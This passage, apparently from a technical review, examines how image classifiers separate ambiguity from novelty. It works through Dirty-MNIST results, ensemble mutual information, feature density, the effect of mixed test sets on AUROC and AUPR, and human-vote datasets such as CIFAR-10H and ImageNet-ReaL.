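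Mukhoti and colleagues say that the densities of digits and clothing do not overlap in ResNet-18, and conclude that the network has no feature collapse. But an AUROC of 99.91 implies a slight overlap, with about one pair in 1,100 in the wrong order. They attribute the overlap in the other two networks to feature collapse, though they acknowledge in a footnote that densities can overlap for other reasons. One Gaussian per class may describe a small network's features badly.

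### Why entropy fails on clothing

A network's output for a shoe is arbitrary, and the results support this. In Mukhoti and colleagues' histograms, the entropies of the clothing images are spread over much of the scale and overlap heavily with those of the ambiguous digits. Clothing tends to have a higher entropy than digits, or the AUROC would be near 50, but the tendency is too weak to identify which of two high-entropy images is the shoe.

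Their proposition about ensembles explains why a single network can get the order wrong. If an ensemble's MI for a shoe exceeds its MI for a scrawl by more than δ, and its predictive entropies for the two images differ by at most ε, then at least one network in the ensemble gives the shoe a softmax entropy that is lower than the scrawl's by more than δ − ε.

The proof takes two steps. The average entropy of the networks is the predictive entropy minus MI, so

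average entropy (shoe) − average entropy (scrawl) = difference in predictive entropy − difference in MI < ε − δ.

At least one network must have a difference below ε − δ, because if every network's difference were ε − δ or more, their average would be too, which contradicts the inequality. The result is only informative when δ is larger than ε, since otherwise that network might still give the shoe the higher entropy.

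Suppose three networks each assign probabilities to two classes. All three output (0.5, 0.5) for the scrawl, but for the shoe they output (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5).

| | Network A | Network B | Network C | Average entropy | Predictive entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy for the scrawl | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Entropy for the shoe | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.693 | 0.245 |

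MI correctly identifies the shoe as the novel input. Networks A and B, used alone, would assign the shoe less uncertainty than the other image, and network C would assign the two equal uncertainty. A user who trains only one network can't tell which of these they have.

The claim became more careful between versions as the mathematics got stronger. In 2021, Mukhoti and colleagues proved only that one network's entropy for the first image is lower than that of some network, possibly a different one, for the second. They nevertheless concluded that softmax entropy "cannot" capture epistemic uncertainty. The CVPR version proves that a single network puts the two images in the wrong order, and concludes that its entropy "might not" capture epistemic uncertainty. The softer wording is right, because the proposition doesn't establish how many networks make this mistake, applies only to pairs of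 images with similar predictive entropy, and assumes that the ensemble's MI is a good guide to novelty.

Mukhoti and colleagues also measured how much the softmax entropy of novel images varies between networks. They trained 30 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers. The entropy histograms differed considerably, so a cut-off that works for one network may fail for another. They then tried to predict this variation from the ensemble's average output and MI alone, assuming that the networks' outputs follow a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities). For more than 98% of the images, the actual variance was at least as large as predicted.

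### Why density should treat clean and ambiguous digits alike

Dirty-MNIST contains many clean digits and many ambiguous ones, so both kinds should get a high density. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the densities of the two kinds do overlap.

The Gaussians do this partly because of the repeated labels. If an ambiguous image is labelled 4 six times and 9 four times, its features count six times towards the Gaussian for 4 and four times towards the Gaussian for 9. Both Gaussians then widen towards the region between the two digits.

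A simplified example with one feature shows the effect. Suppose clean 4s have values around −3 and clean 9s around 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Ambiguous digits have values around 0 with the same standard deviation, and half are labelled 4 and half 9. A novel image has a value of 6.

| Image | Distance to the nearest clean centre | Density, Gaussians fitted to clean digits only | Density, Gaussians fitted to equal parts clean and ambiguous digits |
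|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 9, at 3 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.083 |
| Ambiguous digit, at 0 | 3 | 0.0044 | 0.157 |
| Novel image, at 6 | 3 | 0.0022 | 0.0049 |

Distance can't separate the ambiguous digit from the novel image, because they are equally far from the nearest centre. Gaussians fitted to clean digits hardly help, since they give both images a tiny density. Gaussians fitted to the mixture of clean and ambiguous digits are centred at −1.5 and 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.8, so the ambiguous digit lies well inside them. Its density is higher than the clean digit's, and both densities are at least 17 times the novel image's. DDU's success on Dirty-MNIST thus depends on having ambiguous digits in the training set as well as on the choice of Gaussians.

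Another problem with DUQ is that it uses an image's closeness to the nearest class centre both to choose the class and to detect novelty. During training, a digit with conflicting labels pushes the network away from a confident match with either centre, since neither label is right every time. Low closeness is then correct as a prediction for the ambiguous digit, but it also wrongly marks the digit as novel. Mukhoti and colleagues made a similar criticism of SNGP, which replaces the softmax layer with a Gaussian process (a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data). In the form they tested, SNGP gives a single uncertainty that cannot be split into ambiguity and novelty.

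### How much the 99.9 shows

ResNet-18 has the residual connections and spectral normalization that DDU relies on, while LeNet and VGG-16 have neither, but the three networks also differ in depth and in how many features they produce. DDU's version of ResNet-18 includes two smaller changes as well. It averages neighbouring values wherever it shrinks the image, instead of keeping one value in four, and it uses an activation function that lets a little of each negative value through. The published table doesn't include the obvious comparison, a plain ResNet-18 without spectral normalization.

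Experiments on other data help only partly. On CIFAR-10, residual connections seemed to matter more than normalization. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the effect of normalization depended on which novel images were used. With house numbers as the novel images, the density of a wide residual network scored 87.54 without normalization and 87.53 with it. With Tiny-ImageNet, the scores were 78.13 without normalization and 83.13 with it.

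Mukhoti and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on a small artificial dataset, two interlocking half-moons of points in the plane. They trained two four-layer networks of the same width, one with a residual connection and one without. The density from the network with the residual connection was high only near the data, as it should be, while the other network's density was unreliable. An ensemble of three networks was uncertain only along the border between the moons and confident everywhere else, even far from the data. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the dataset, which leads all the networks to extrapolate in the same way.

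The theoretical argument for spectral normalization doesn't carry over to these networks either. A residual block outputs x + f(x). If f stretches distances by at most a factor L, two inputs that are d apart leave the block at least (1 − L)d apart, so a block with L below 1 can never merge them. On Dirty-MNIST, Mukhoti and colleagues chose a coefficient of 3 by cross-validation, which allows a single layer to stretch distances threefold. The lower bound is then negative, so it no longer rules out merging. The 99.91 is good evidence that this network kept clothing apart from digits, although no theorem guaranteed that it would.

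Clothing is also easy to detect as novel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average pixel brightness is about 0.29 in Fashion-MNIST and 0.13 in MNIST, so a detector that used only brightness would catch many of the novel images. Weiss and colleagues likewise found that an autoencoder's reconstruction error separated clothing from ordinary digits almost perfectly. We can't infer from a score near 100 on this pair how well a method would detect handwritten letters, which look much more like digits. On ImageNet, where the novel images were harder to recognize, DDU's AUROC was only in the low seventies.

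The experiment also leaves out ensembles, the most natural rival to density, even though Mukhoti and colleagues present an ensemble's MI as the other score that isolates epistemic uncertainty. It shows that density beats softmax entropy, which was never meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty. Later papers that reuse the test include more methods.

#### Calibration error as a measure of the ambiguity score

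The CVPR version uses calibration error as its evidence that softmax entropy measures ambiguity. All three networks had an error between 2.1% and 2.4%, and Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that softmax outputs capture aleatoric uncertainty well, even without residual connections or normalization.

Calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, is a weak measure of how well a network detects ambiguity because it can be zero even when the ambiguity score is useless. For example, a network that is 80% accurate on Dirty-MNIST and gives every answer a probability of 0.8 has zero calibration error. If it also spreads the remaining 0.2 in the same way each time, its entropy is the same for every image, so entropy cannot distinguish clear digits from ambiguous ones.

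In a more direct test in the 2021 version, Mukhoti and colleagues used ResNet-18's softmax entropy to separate MNIST from Ambiguous-MNIST and got an AUROC of 89.65. That is a good result, and the score could hardly reach 100 because many images in Ambiguous-MNIST have nearly certain labels. A rank correlation between the network's entropy and the entropy of the known label odds would be an even better test.

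### The active-learning test

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested the scores in active learning, where a program that confuses ambiguity with novelty wastes the expert's labels.

The pool held 1,000 MNIST digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Mukhoti and colleagues started each run with a training set of 20 random MNIST digits. In each round, they added the five pool images with the highest score, with their labels, and retrained the network, until the set had 300 images. They measured accuracy on ordinary MNIST test digits. They compared these scores: softmax entropy, DDU's feature density, the predictive entropy and MI of three ResNet-18s, the feature density of VGG-16, and the scores of SNGP and DUQ.

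DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images, while accuracy with softmax entropy peaked at about 50%. MI from the ensemble also did well. Predictive entropy, VGG-16's density, SNGP and DUQ were all clearly worse than DDU and MI.

A pool of clean MNIST digits provides a useful baseline, because there the choice of score matters less.

| Score | Labelled images needed for 90% accuracy, clean pool |
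|---|---|
| MI, three networks | 155 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 160 |
| Predictive entropy, three networks | 185 |
| Softmax entropy | 245 |

Softmax entropy was the slowest even here, but it reached 90%, whereas in the pool full of ambiguous digits it stayed well below that. The same pattern appeared in the 2021 version, which began with 50 labelled digits instead of 20. DDU reached 85% accuracy with 265 images, while softmax entropy peaked at 58%. Mukhoti and colleagues also counted the ambiguous images in each round of that version, and found that softmax entropy and predictive entropy picked a much larger share of them than density and MI did. The difference grew with the training set.

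This count is the most direct evidence that confusing ambiguity with novelty caused the poor accuracy. The test is also harder than the one with clothing because the first 20 training images were all clean. At the start, an ambiguous digit was therefore somewhat novel to the network, so selecting it for novelty was partly justified. Ambiguous digits become familiar only after a few of them have entered the training set, which may be why the gap widened with time.

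Two features of the setup make it hard to tell how much of the gap is due to ambiguity. The first is the ratio of 60 ambiguous digits to each clean one, which Mukhoti and colleagues chose to make the problem severe. Picking images at random from this pool would yield about five clean digits in the whole run, so a score that favors neither kind would do badly. A less extreme ratio would probably shrink the gap.

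The second is duplication. If the pool held ten copies of each ambiguous image, as the released training set does, the five highest scores in a round could all belong to copies of one image. A score that is high for ambiguous digits would then waste labels on repeats as well as on ambiguous images. Using a pool of 60,000 different ambiguous images would separate the two effects.

With 240 labelled images, DDU also has only about 24 per class, while ResNet-18 normally produces 512 features. A covariance matrix estimated from 24 points in 512 dimensions has no inverse, so the Gaussian has no density without a correction, such as adding a small constant to the diagonal. The corrected densities can be extreme. With 1% of Dirty-MNIST as training data, the average log density of the test images was about −270 trillion, against −1,279 with 10%. At this scale the score mostly measures how far an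 image's features lie outside the narrow range that the labelled images span. That was evidently enough to choose useful images, but the ranking may depend on the size of the correction.

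## Measuring the separation of clean, ambiguous and novel inputs

Experiments of the Dirty-MNIST type use three groups of images (clean digits, ambiguous digits and clothing) and two scores, one for ambiguity and one for novelty. Measuring how well each score separates each of the three pairs of groups takes six AUROCs. The table gives the values to expect if each score measures only what it is meant to measure.

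| Pair of groups | Ambiguity score | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous and clean | Near 1, ambiguous higher | Near 0.5 |
| Novel and clean | Near 0.5, if novel inputs count as unambiguous | Near 1, novel higher |
| Novel and ambiguous | Near 1, ambiguous higher, on the same assumption | Near 1, novel higher |

The ideal AUROC is 0.5 in two cells, because the score should not separate the two groups there. Researchers dispute the assumption behind the two lower cells of the ambiguity column.

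The third row doesn't follow from the other two. If every ambiguous digit and every item of clothing has a higher novelty score than every clean digit, both AUROCs against clean digits are 1, but the AUROC for clothing against ambiguous digits could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Published studies rarely report every comparison in the table. Mukhoti and colleagues listed ten papers on uncertainty and novelty detection from 2016 to 2020. Only two had tried MI, and none had examined whether their scores confused ambiguous inputs with novel ones. Weiss and colleagues reported four of the six comparisons, leaving out the third row.

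Most papers give two numbers. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (Borras, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports one AUROC for separating ambiguous digits from clean ones and another for separating clothing from all digits. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) also compares clothing with all digits, but it tests its ambiguity score by how well it identifies wrong answers, which is not one of the six comparisons. *GEM-FI* (Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò, 2026) uses both kinds of score but has no ambiguous group, so its results fill only the middle row.

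### AUROC against a mixed test set

Clothing against all digits merges two cells of the novelty column, and the result depends on the make-up of the digits. Let N be a random novel image and D a random image from an in-distribution test set in which a share w is clean and the rest is ambiguous. The AUROC is the probability that N scores higher than D. With probability w, D is clean, and N then wins as often as it does against clean digits alone. Otherwise D is ambiguous, and N wins as often as it does against ambiguous digits alone. Therefore

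AUROC(mixed) = w · AUROC(clean) + (1 − w) · AUROC(ambiguous).

The formula also holds for scores with ties.

A hypothetical novelty score might separate novel inputs from clean digits with an AUROC of 0.98, but from ambiguous digits with an AUROC of 0.70. Such a score would often be higher for ambiguous digits than for novel inputs.

| Clean to ambiguous | Calculation | AUROC(mixed) |
|---|---|---|
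| 1:1 | (0.98 + 0.70) / 2 | 0.84 |
| 1:6 | (0.98 + 6 × 0.70) / 7 | 0.74 |

Both rows use the same network, score and images. The Dirty-MNIST paper describes a 1:1 mix, but the released test set has a 1:6 mix, so two groups following the same instructions could publish results ten points apart. The size of the gap depends on the score, and a score with the same distribution on clean and ambiguous digits gives the same AUROC for either mix.

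The calculation that gave a lower bound of 99.82 for ResNet-18's density against ambiguous digits works for any mix. If a fraction w of the digits are clean, the AUROC against ambiguous digits is at least (AUROC(mixed) − w) / (1 − w). The bound is much weaker for lower scores, and in an even mix, a mixed AUROC of 0.84 guarantees only 0.68 against ambiguous digits. If papers also reported the AUROC against clean digits alone, readers could calculate the AUROC against ambiguous digits exactly.

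### Bayesian networks with few bits

Borras and colleagues used the test to find how coarsely one can store a network's weights before its two scores stop working. Their networks are Bayesian, so each weight is a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single number. To classify an image, the program draws 100 sets of weights from these curves and treats the 100 outputs like those of an ensemble. The average entropy of the outputs is the ambiguity score, and their MI is the novelty score.

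The network is small, with two hidden layers of 100 units. The four researchers trained it on clean and ambiguous digits together, first as an ordinary network for 1,500 passes through the data, then for another 1,000 with a bell curve in place of each fixed weight. The schedule for the second stage comes from a 2025 doctoral thesis on running neural networks on embedded and analog hardware, written by one of the four, Bernhard Klein. The researchers rounded the parameters of the bell curves, the weights drawn from them, or both.

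| What is rounded | Bits | Accuracy on clean digits | AUROC, ambiguous against clean | AUROC, clothing against all digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 97.55 | 97.01 | 84.70 |
| Both | 4 | 97.34 | 96.16 | 86.41 |
| Both | 3 | 96.80 | 94.94 | 74.66 |
| Curve parameters | 4 | 97.39 | 96.50 | 84.55 |
| Curve parameters | 3 | 96.51 | 94.14 | 93.12 |
| Drawn weights | 4 | 97.66 | 96.20 | 75.36 |
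| Drawn weights | 3 | 97.26 | 95.91 | 77.93 |
| Drawn weights | 2 | 96.35 | 94.70 | 59.91 |

Borras and colleagues conclude that four bits largely preserve the separation of the two uncertainties and that three bits do not. The scores for ambiguous digits fall slowly and steadily as the number of bits decreases. The clothing scores are erratic, and the best one, 93.12, comes from a three-bit network that the researchers describe as degraded. With the sampled weights rounded, three bits also did better than four. The table has no error bars, so differences of several points may only reflect chance variation between training runs.

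They also don't give the sizes of their test sets, so the mix behind the clothing column is unknown. At full precision the AUROC is 84.70. With a 1:1 mix, the AUROC against ambiguous digits alone could be as low as 69. With a 1:6 mix it would be at least 82, and the same network could then score as high as 91 on an even mix. The 84.70 looks no better than the 83 to 84 that Mukhoti and colleagues obtained from the softmax entropy of a single network, but a fair comparison would need the same mix.

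The AUROC for ambiguous against clean digits doesn't have this problem, since each group contains only one kind of input, but it still varies between papers. This small network reached 97.01, while the much larger ResNet-18 in the 2021 version of the DDU paper reached 89.65. Averaging the entropy over 100 sets of weights may explain part of the gap, as may differences in image preparation between the two papers, such as added noise.

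The name Dirty-MNIST can also be confusing, because Borras and colleagues count Fashion-MNIST as part of the dataset, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues use the name only for the two sets of digits.

### Evidential networks and a different measure

Yoon and Kim tested an *evidential* network, which outputs a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. One run of one network therefore gives both the probability of each class and a measure of how certain those probabilities are. An ordinary Dirichlet usually has a single peak, so it poorly represents an image that might be a 7 or a 9. Their flexible version can have one peak per plausible class. The ambiguity and novelty scores are two parts of the variance of the label.

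They trained a small convolutional network on Dirty-MNIST and compared it with seven other methods, five of which are in the table. Both test columns show the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), multiplied by 100.

| Method | Accuracy on Dirty-MNIST | AUPR, right against wrong answers (ambiguity score) | AUPR, all digits against clothing (novelty score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 83.90 | 96.01 | 98.10 |
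| Dropout | 84.13 | 96.09 | 94.68 |
| DDU | 84.05 | 82.73 | 98.49 |
| Ordinary evidential network | 77.37 | 95.19 | 92.23 |
| DAEDL (evidential, with feature density) | 84.12 | 95.93 | 99.44 |
| Flexible evidential network | 84.28 | 96.17 | 99.76 |

AUPR is harder to interpret than AUROC. In the clothing column, precision is the share of images accepted as digits that are digits, and recall is the share of digits accepted. AUPR averages the precision over all levels of recall. Ordering the images at random gives a precision equal to the share of digits in the test set, which for 10,000 items of clothing is 0.67 with 20,000 digits and 0.875 with 70,000.

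AUPR therefore depends on the number of digits relative to clothing as well as on the mix of digits. If the scores of digits and clothing follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.84, the AUPR is about 0.91 with 20,000 digits and 0.97 with 70,000. So the AUPR of 98.10 for softmax confidence conflicts less than it seems to with the AUROC of 83 to 84 for softmax entropy in Mukhoti and colleagues' networks. A network can also have a high AUPR and still fail in the way the dataset was designed to expose. The ordinary evidential network had an AUPR of 92.23, yet Yoon and Kim's histogram shows that its novelty scores for ambiguous digits and clothing overlap heavily.

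The column for wrong answers also has a high baseline: about 84% of the answers are right, so a random order would score about 84. DDU's 82.73 is no better than chance. This is odd because DDU's ambiguity score is softmax entropy, which should rank images much as softmax confidence does. The most likely explanation is that this entry used DDU's feature density, which is supposed to ignore ambiguity.

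Detecting wrong answers is also an indirect test of an ambiguity score. The labels of ambiguous digits are random draws, so even a network that predicted the exact probabilities would be wrong 40% of the time on images with a 60/40 split between two labels, and no score could predict which answers would be wrong. Some mistakes on clean digits come from poor training and have nothing to do with ambiguity.

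### Plots of entropy against mutual information

Many papers also show the separation as a scatter plot of test images, with the networks' average entropy on the horizontal axis and their MI on the vertical axis. Borras and colleagues judge disentanglement mainly by these plots and interpret the corners as follows.

- **Bottom left (low entropy, low MI).** The networks are confident and agree. Clean digits belong here.
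- **Bottom right (high entropy, low MI).** The networks all split their probability in about the same way. Ambiguous digits belong here.
- **Top left (low entropy, high MI).** Each network is confident, but they choose different classes. They expect clothing here.

The top right corner is always empty because average entropy and MI add up to the predictive entropy, which cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.303 nats, for ten classes. All points therefore lie on or below a straight line from 2.303 on one axis to 2.303 on the other. The height of points in the top left is also limited, because M equally weighted networks can produce an MI of at most ln M, which is 1.609 nats for five networks.

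A plot can show a failure that is hard to see from accuracy alone. Borras and colleagues compared two activation functions, which a network applies to the output of each unit, with the drawn weights rounded to seven bits. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, clean digits were separate but ambiguous digits and clothing were mixed together. With SoftPlus, a smooth version of ReLU, the three groups formed separate clusters, but accuracy on clean digits was only slightly higher. When they rounded both parameters and drawn weights to three bits, ambiguous digits and clothing partly overlapped again, and at two bits all the points collapsed into a narrow region.

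Mohammed and colleagues draw the same kind of plot for GEM-FI, a single network with three output heads that stand in for the members of an ensemble. A small extra component sets each head's weight for each image. They trained one version on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. In-distribution images cluster at the bottom left, and novel or corrupted images mostly appear further up, where MI is higher. Because the test images include no deliberately ambiguous ones, the plots cannot show whether GEM-FI keeps ambiguous inputs apart from novel ones. Some panels separate right answers from wrong ones, but wrong answers are a poor substitute for ambiguous images.

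Entropy and MI detect novelty almost equally well on these data. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the results table gives an AUROC of 94.83 for entropy and 95.41 for MI, although the accompanying text lists 95.41 as the value for entropy. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the values are 88.94 and 89.22. The two measures usually perform similarly on test sets with few ambiguous images.

The choice of entropy for the horizontal axis also matters. Borras and colleagues plot the average entropy of the individual outputs, so points can appear at the top left. Mohammed and colleagues call their axis aleatoric, but they compute MI by subtracting the heads' average entropy from the entropy of the final output, and they don't make clear which of the two entropies they plot. If they plot the entropy of the final output, MI can't normally exceed it, so the top left is empty however well the method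 works, and a novel image on which the heads disagree completely lies on the diagonal.

### Ambiguity scores for novel inputs

The papers disagree about where clothing images should fall. Borras and colleagues want a novel input to have high MI and a softmax entropy close to zero. Mukhoti and colleagues hold that aleatoric uncertainty is undefined for such an input and that its softmax entropy is arbitrary.

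The ambiguity score measures the spread of labels among the ten digits, so it is undefined for an image of a shoe. One could argue for a score of zero because people have no doubt that the image shows a shoe, but "shoe" is not one of the network's classes.

An example shows why no value can be correct. Two sources of digits might each produce a shoe once in a billion images. One always labels the shoe "2", so its label entropy for shoes is 0. The other picks a digit at random, so its label entropy is 2.303. A training set of 120,000 images from either source will almost certainly contain no shoe, so the two sets will look alike. Making shoes even rarer would not change either entropy. A network trained on digits therefore has no evidence to favor any value from 0 to 2.303 over another.

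A more practical argument for low entropy is that high entropy limits MI, since the two scores can't add up to more than 2.303. But this only rules out very high entropy, because an entropy of 0.5 still allows an MI of 1.8. The argument also doesn't apply to feature density, which the softmax output doesn't limit in this way.

GEM-FI's training pushes novel inputs the other way, because it includes a term that rewards high entropy of the final output on them. If three equally weighted heads each put all their probability on a different digit, the entropy is only ln 3, or 1.099. Ignoring a gate that rescales the final probabilities, the entropy can reach 2.303, the maximum for ten digits, only if the individual heads spread their probability too. Mohammed and colleagues may therefore get better novelty detection from their entropy score while moving novel inputs towards the region where ambiguous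 ones belong.

If the ambiguity score of a novel input has no correct value, the two lower cells in the table's ambiguity column have no target. They are still useful for judging how risky it would be to use entropy alone to detect novelty. For example, the 83.01 for ResNet-18's entropy against clothing is evidence against entropy as a novelty detector, but not as a measure of ambiguity. Likewise, only the height of a novel point matters in a scatter plot. Clothing in the upper middle is as well separated as clothing at the top left, provided that a horizontal line divides it from all the digits.

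Four comparisons remain: ambiguous against clean for the ambiguity score, and all three for the novelty score. The target for the novelty score on ambiguous and clean digits is debatable. Mukhoti and colleagues found that feature density doesn't distinguish the two groups, which fits a target of 0.5. Yoon and Kim say that an ideal method gives ambiguous digits higher epistemic uncertainty than clean ones, and clothing the highest, and they attribute this ordering to the benchmark's design.

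The scores they use measure different things. Density measures how familiar an image is, and after training on both kinds of digit a network should find both familiar. The evidential score measures how precisely the network knows the odds of each label, and even odds are harder to pin down than near-certain ones. For an ordinary Dirichlet with total evidence α₀ and average class probabilities p̄(c), it equals

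Σ p̄(c) · (1 − p̄(c)) / (α₀ + 1), summed over the classes.

Suppose a network assigns total evidence of 10 to each of two digits. The digit with odds of 50 to 50 gets a novelty score of 0.5/11 = 0.045, and the one with odds of 99 to 1 gets 0.0198/11 = 0.0018, about 25 times less. For the two scores to match, the ambiguous digit would need total evidence of about 277. This score will therefore tend to rank ambiguous digits above clean ones even when the network has equal evidence for both. Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it could be close to 1 for ambiguous versus clean digits even if clothing scored far higher than both.

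For the remaining pair, both views agree that a novelty score should rank clothing above ambiguous digits. Dirty-MNIST exists for this comparison, but all the headline results report it only as part of a mixture.

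## Using disagreement between human labellers as the measure of ambiguity

The ambiguous digits in Dirty-MNIST come from a decoder, and their label odds come from five small networks. Researchers can avoid both by showing ordinary photographs to several people and asking each for a label. A photograph is clear if everyone answers "cat" and ambiguous if the answers divide between "cat" and "dog", and the entropy of the votes measures how ambiguous it is. A good ambiguity score should rank the photographs in the same order as the vote entropy. Because no decoder made the photographs, a network also can't pick out the ambiguous ones by the smooth strokes a decoder produces.

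Suppose 51 people look at one blurry photograph, and 30 choose cat, 18 dog and 3 deer. The shares are 0.588, 0.353 and 0.059, so the entropy is

−0.588 ln 0.588 − 0.353 ln 0.353 − 0.059 ln 0.059 = 0.85 nats.

The three deer votes matter more than their number suggests, since the entropy would be 0.66 without them.

### CIFAR-10H

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected human labels for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and named the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and people label sharp photographs of distinct objects so reliably that a few answers per image would show hardly any disagreement.

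The 2,571 participants took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person sorted 200 images by clicking one of ten labels arranged around the picture. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and Peterson and colleagues dropped the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. That left 511,400 votes, an average of 51 per image, with a range of 47 to 63. The share of an image's votes that went to each class is the estimate of p(y|x).

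Researchers can also use the votes to check what a classifier learns about ambiguity when each training image has a single label. Peterson and colleagues further trained a CIFAR-10 VGG network in several ways and measured its cross-entropy against the votes on held-out images. Training on the original labels gave 0.54, and training on the vote shares gave 0.34. Labels drawn at random from the votes, much as in Dirty-MNIST, did almost as well, at 0.35. The training labels can therefore make a network's probabilities differ from the human vote shares, whichever uncertainty score a researcher computes from those probabilities.

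### ImageNet-ReaL

ImageNet has a thousand classes, too many to show a person at once. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) therefore used six networks to propose labels for each of the 50,000 validation images and asked people only about those labels. On 256 images that five experts had labelled, the proposals included 97.1% of the correct labels. When all the networks agreed with the original ImageNet label, Beyer and colleagues kept it without asking anyone, which left 24,889 images for people to check.

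Five people judged each candidate label. They answered yes if they were 95% sure the object was in the image, no if they were 95% sure it was not, and maybe otherwise. Beyer and colleagues combined the answers with the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each rater's error rate and accounts for it. For animals, they counted the original label as a sixth rater, because telling species apart often takes an expert. The result, ImageNet-ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels on 46,837 images. Beyer and colleagues discarded the other 3,163 images, which had no labels left.

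About 29% of the re-rated images show several objects, or one object with several synonymous labels such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The share in the whole set must be lower, because the set has only 10,716 labels beyond the first on each image. At most 23% of the images can therefore have more than one label. If 29% of the re-rated images do, the share in the whole set is about 14%.

A more thorough count by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, gives a much higher figure. They had people and language models relabel the validation images together, found that 33.3% have more than one correct label, and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. Part of the difference probably comes from the images that Beyer and colleagues never showed to anyone, since six networks can agree on the main object and overlook a second one. Another 3.8% of the images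 contain no object from any ImageNet class, so a test set that researchers treat as in-distribution includes some images that are arguably novel.

Labellers can give a photograph several labels without being in doubt, as when everyone agrees that it shows both a hammer and a nail. Such a photograph is still ambiguous for a classifier that must give one answer, but less ambiguous than the labels suggest, because networks can learn which object the ImageNet labelling process tends to pick. For example, most photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard. Guessing at random among the ReaL labels would match the original label in 29.9% of these photographs, while one of the best networks that Beyer and colleagues tested matched it in 71.1%. The entropy of the ReaL labels therefore overstates how uncertain the network should be about the label it was trained to predict.

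### Weaknesses of votes as ground truth

Measuring ambiguity by disagreement counts careless clicks as ambiguity. If every labeller misclicked on 1% of images, about 40% of perfectly clear images would still get at least one dissenting vote out of 51. The share of images with any disagreement is therefore a poor measure of real ambiguity. One stray vote among 51 gives an entropy of 0.097, which is higher than that of a true 99-to-1 split. Attention checks remove only the most careless labellers. Someone who clicks blindly on a fifth of the images has roughly a 74% chance of getting at least 75% of ten checks right.

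Small numbers of votes give coarse values, and many images tie.

| Votes per image | Possible entropies for a split between two labels | Chance that all votes agree when the true odds are 80 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 6 | 11% |
| 51 | 26 | 0.001% |

With five votes per image, all the labellers agree on about a third of the images with true odds of 80 to 20, so those images look unambiguous. Even a score computed from the true odds could not match the vote entropies exactly.

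Mucsányi and colleagues, who use the entropy of ImageNet-ReaL labels as the true ambiguity in their 2024 benchmark, point out that ties keep the best achievable rank correlation below 1. If a share t of the images ties at zero entropy and the rest all have different values, a score without ties can reach a Spearman correlation of at most √(1 − t³). With only the final ReaL labels, t would be about 0.86 and the maximum about 0.6, or lower, because images with two equally weighted labels also tie. Beyer and colleagues also released the individual answers, which give finer values. But if the half of the images that nobody rated count as unanimous, the maximum is still only about 0.93.

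People and networks can also find different images difficult. In CIFAR-10H, a person spent about four seconds on each tiny image, whereas the network had trained on 50,000 images of the same size and may recognise blurry shapes that puzzle people. Other images are easier for people, who can use knowledge of the world that the network lacks. The votes therefore depend on the labellers' abilities as well as on the image. The clearest example is fine-grained animal classes, which Beyer and colleagues found non-experts often couldn't tell apart. A split vote between two similar species may only mean that the labellers lacked expertise. By the usual definition, this is epistemic uncertainty in the labellers rather than in the network.

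The votes can also contradict the official label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) includes CIFAR-10 test images that appear to be mislabelled, because human votes favour another class. If the voters agree, the entropy is near 0 and the image rightly counts as clear. A test that checks the network's answer against the official label would misjudge such an image.

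### Ambiguous faces and damaged photographs

Votes provide only the ambiguous images, so an experiment on separation must add novel ones. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift in Facial Expression Recognition* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) uses FERPlus, a set of small face photographs, each labelled by ten people who chose among eight categories of emotion. Inoshita and Ueno trained an ensemble of five networks on the majority labels, with average entropy as the ambiguity score and MI as the novelty score. To make novel inputs, they corrupted the 3,563 test faces in eleven ways, such as adding noise or blur, at five strengths.

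They measured disagreement as the share of voters who did not choose the most popular emotion, which is 0.4 for a six-to-four split.

| Test | Average entropy (ambiguity score) | MI (novelty score) |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with disagreement | 0.657 | 0.586 |
| AUROC, faces with high disagreement against the others | 0.897 | 0.861 |
| AUROC, damaged images against undamaged ones | 0.587 | 0.599 |

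Average entropy is better at finding disagreement, and MI is better at finding damage. Inoshita and Ueno conclude that each score responds more strongly to its own source of uncertainty, but accept that the separation is incomplete. Average entropy's advantage on disagreement is clear, since the 95% confidence intervals of the two correlations don't overlap, but MI's advantage on damage is only 0.012.

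The more serious problem is that MI, the score meant to detect novelty, picks out faces that people disagree about (0.861) far more reliably than damaged images (0.599). This is partly because weak damage barely makes a photograph novel. But MI still averaged only 0.699 over five kinds of damage at the highest strength, and reached only 0.754 on 176 images that did not show a face.

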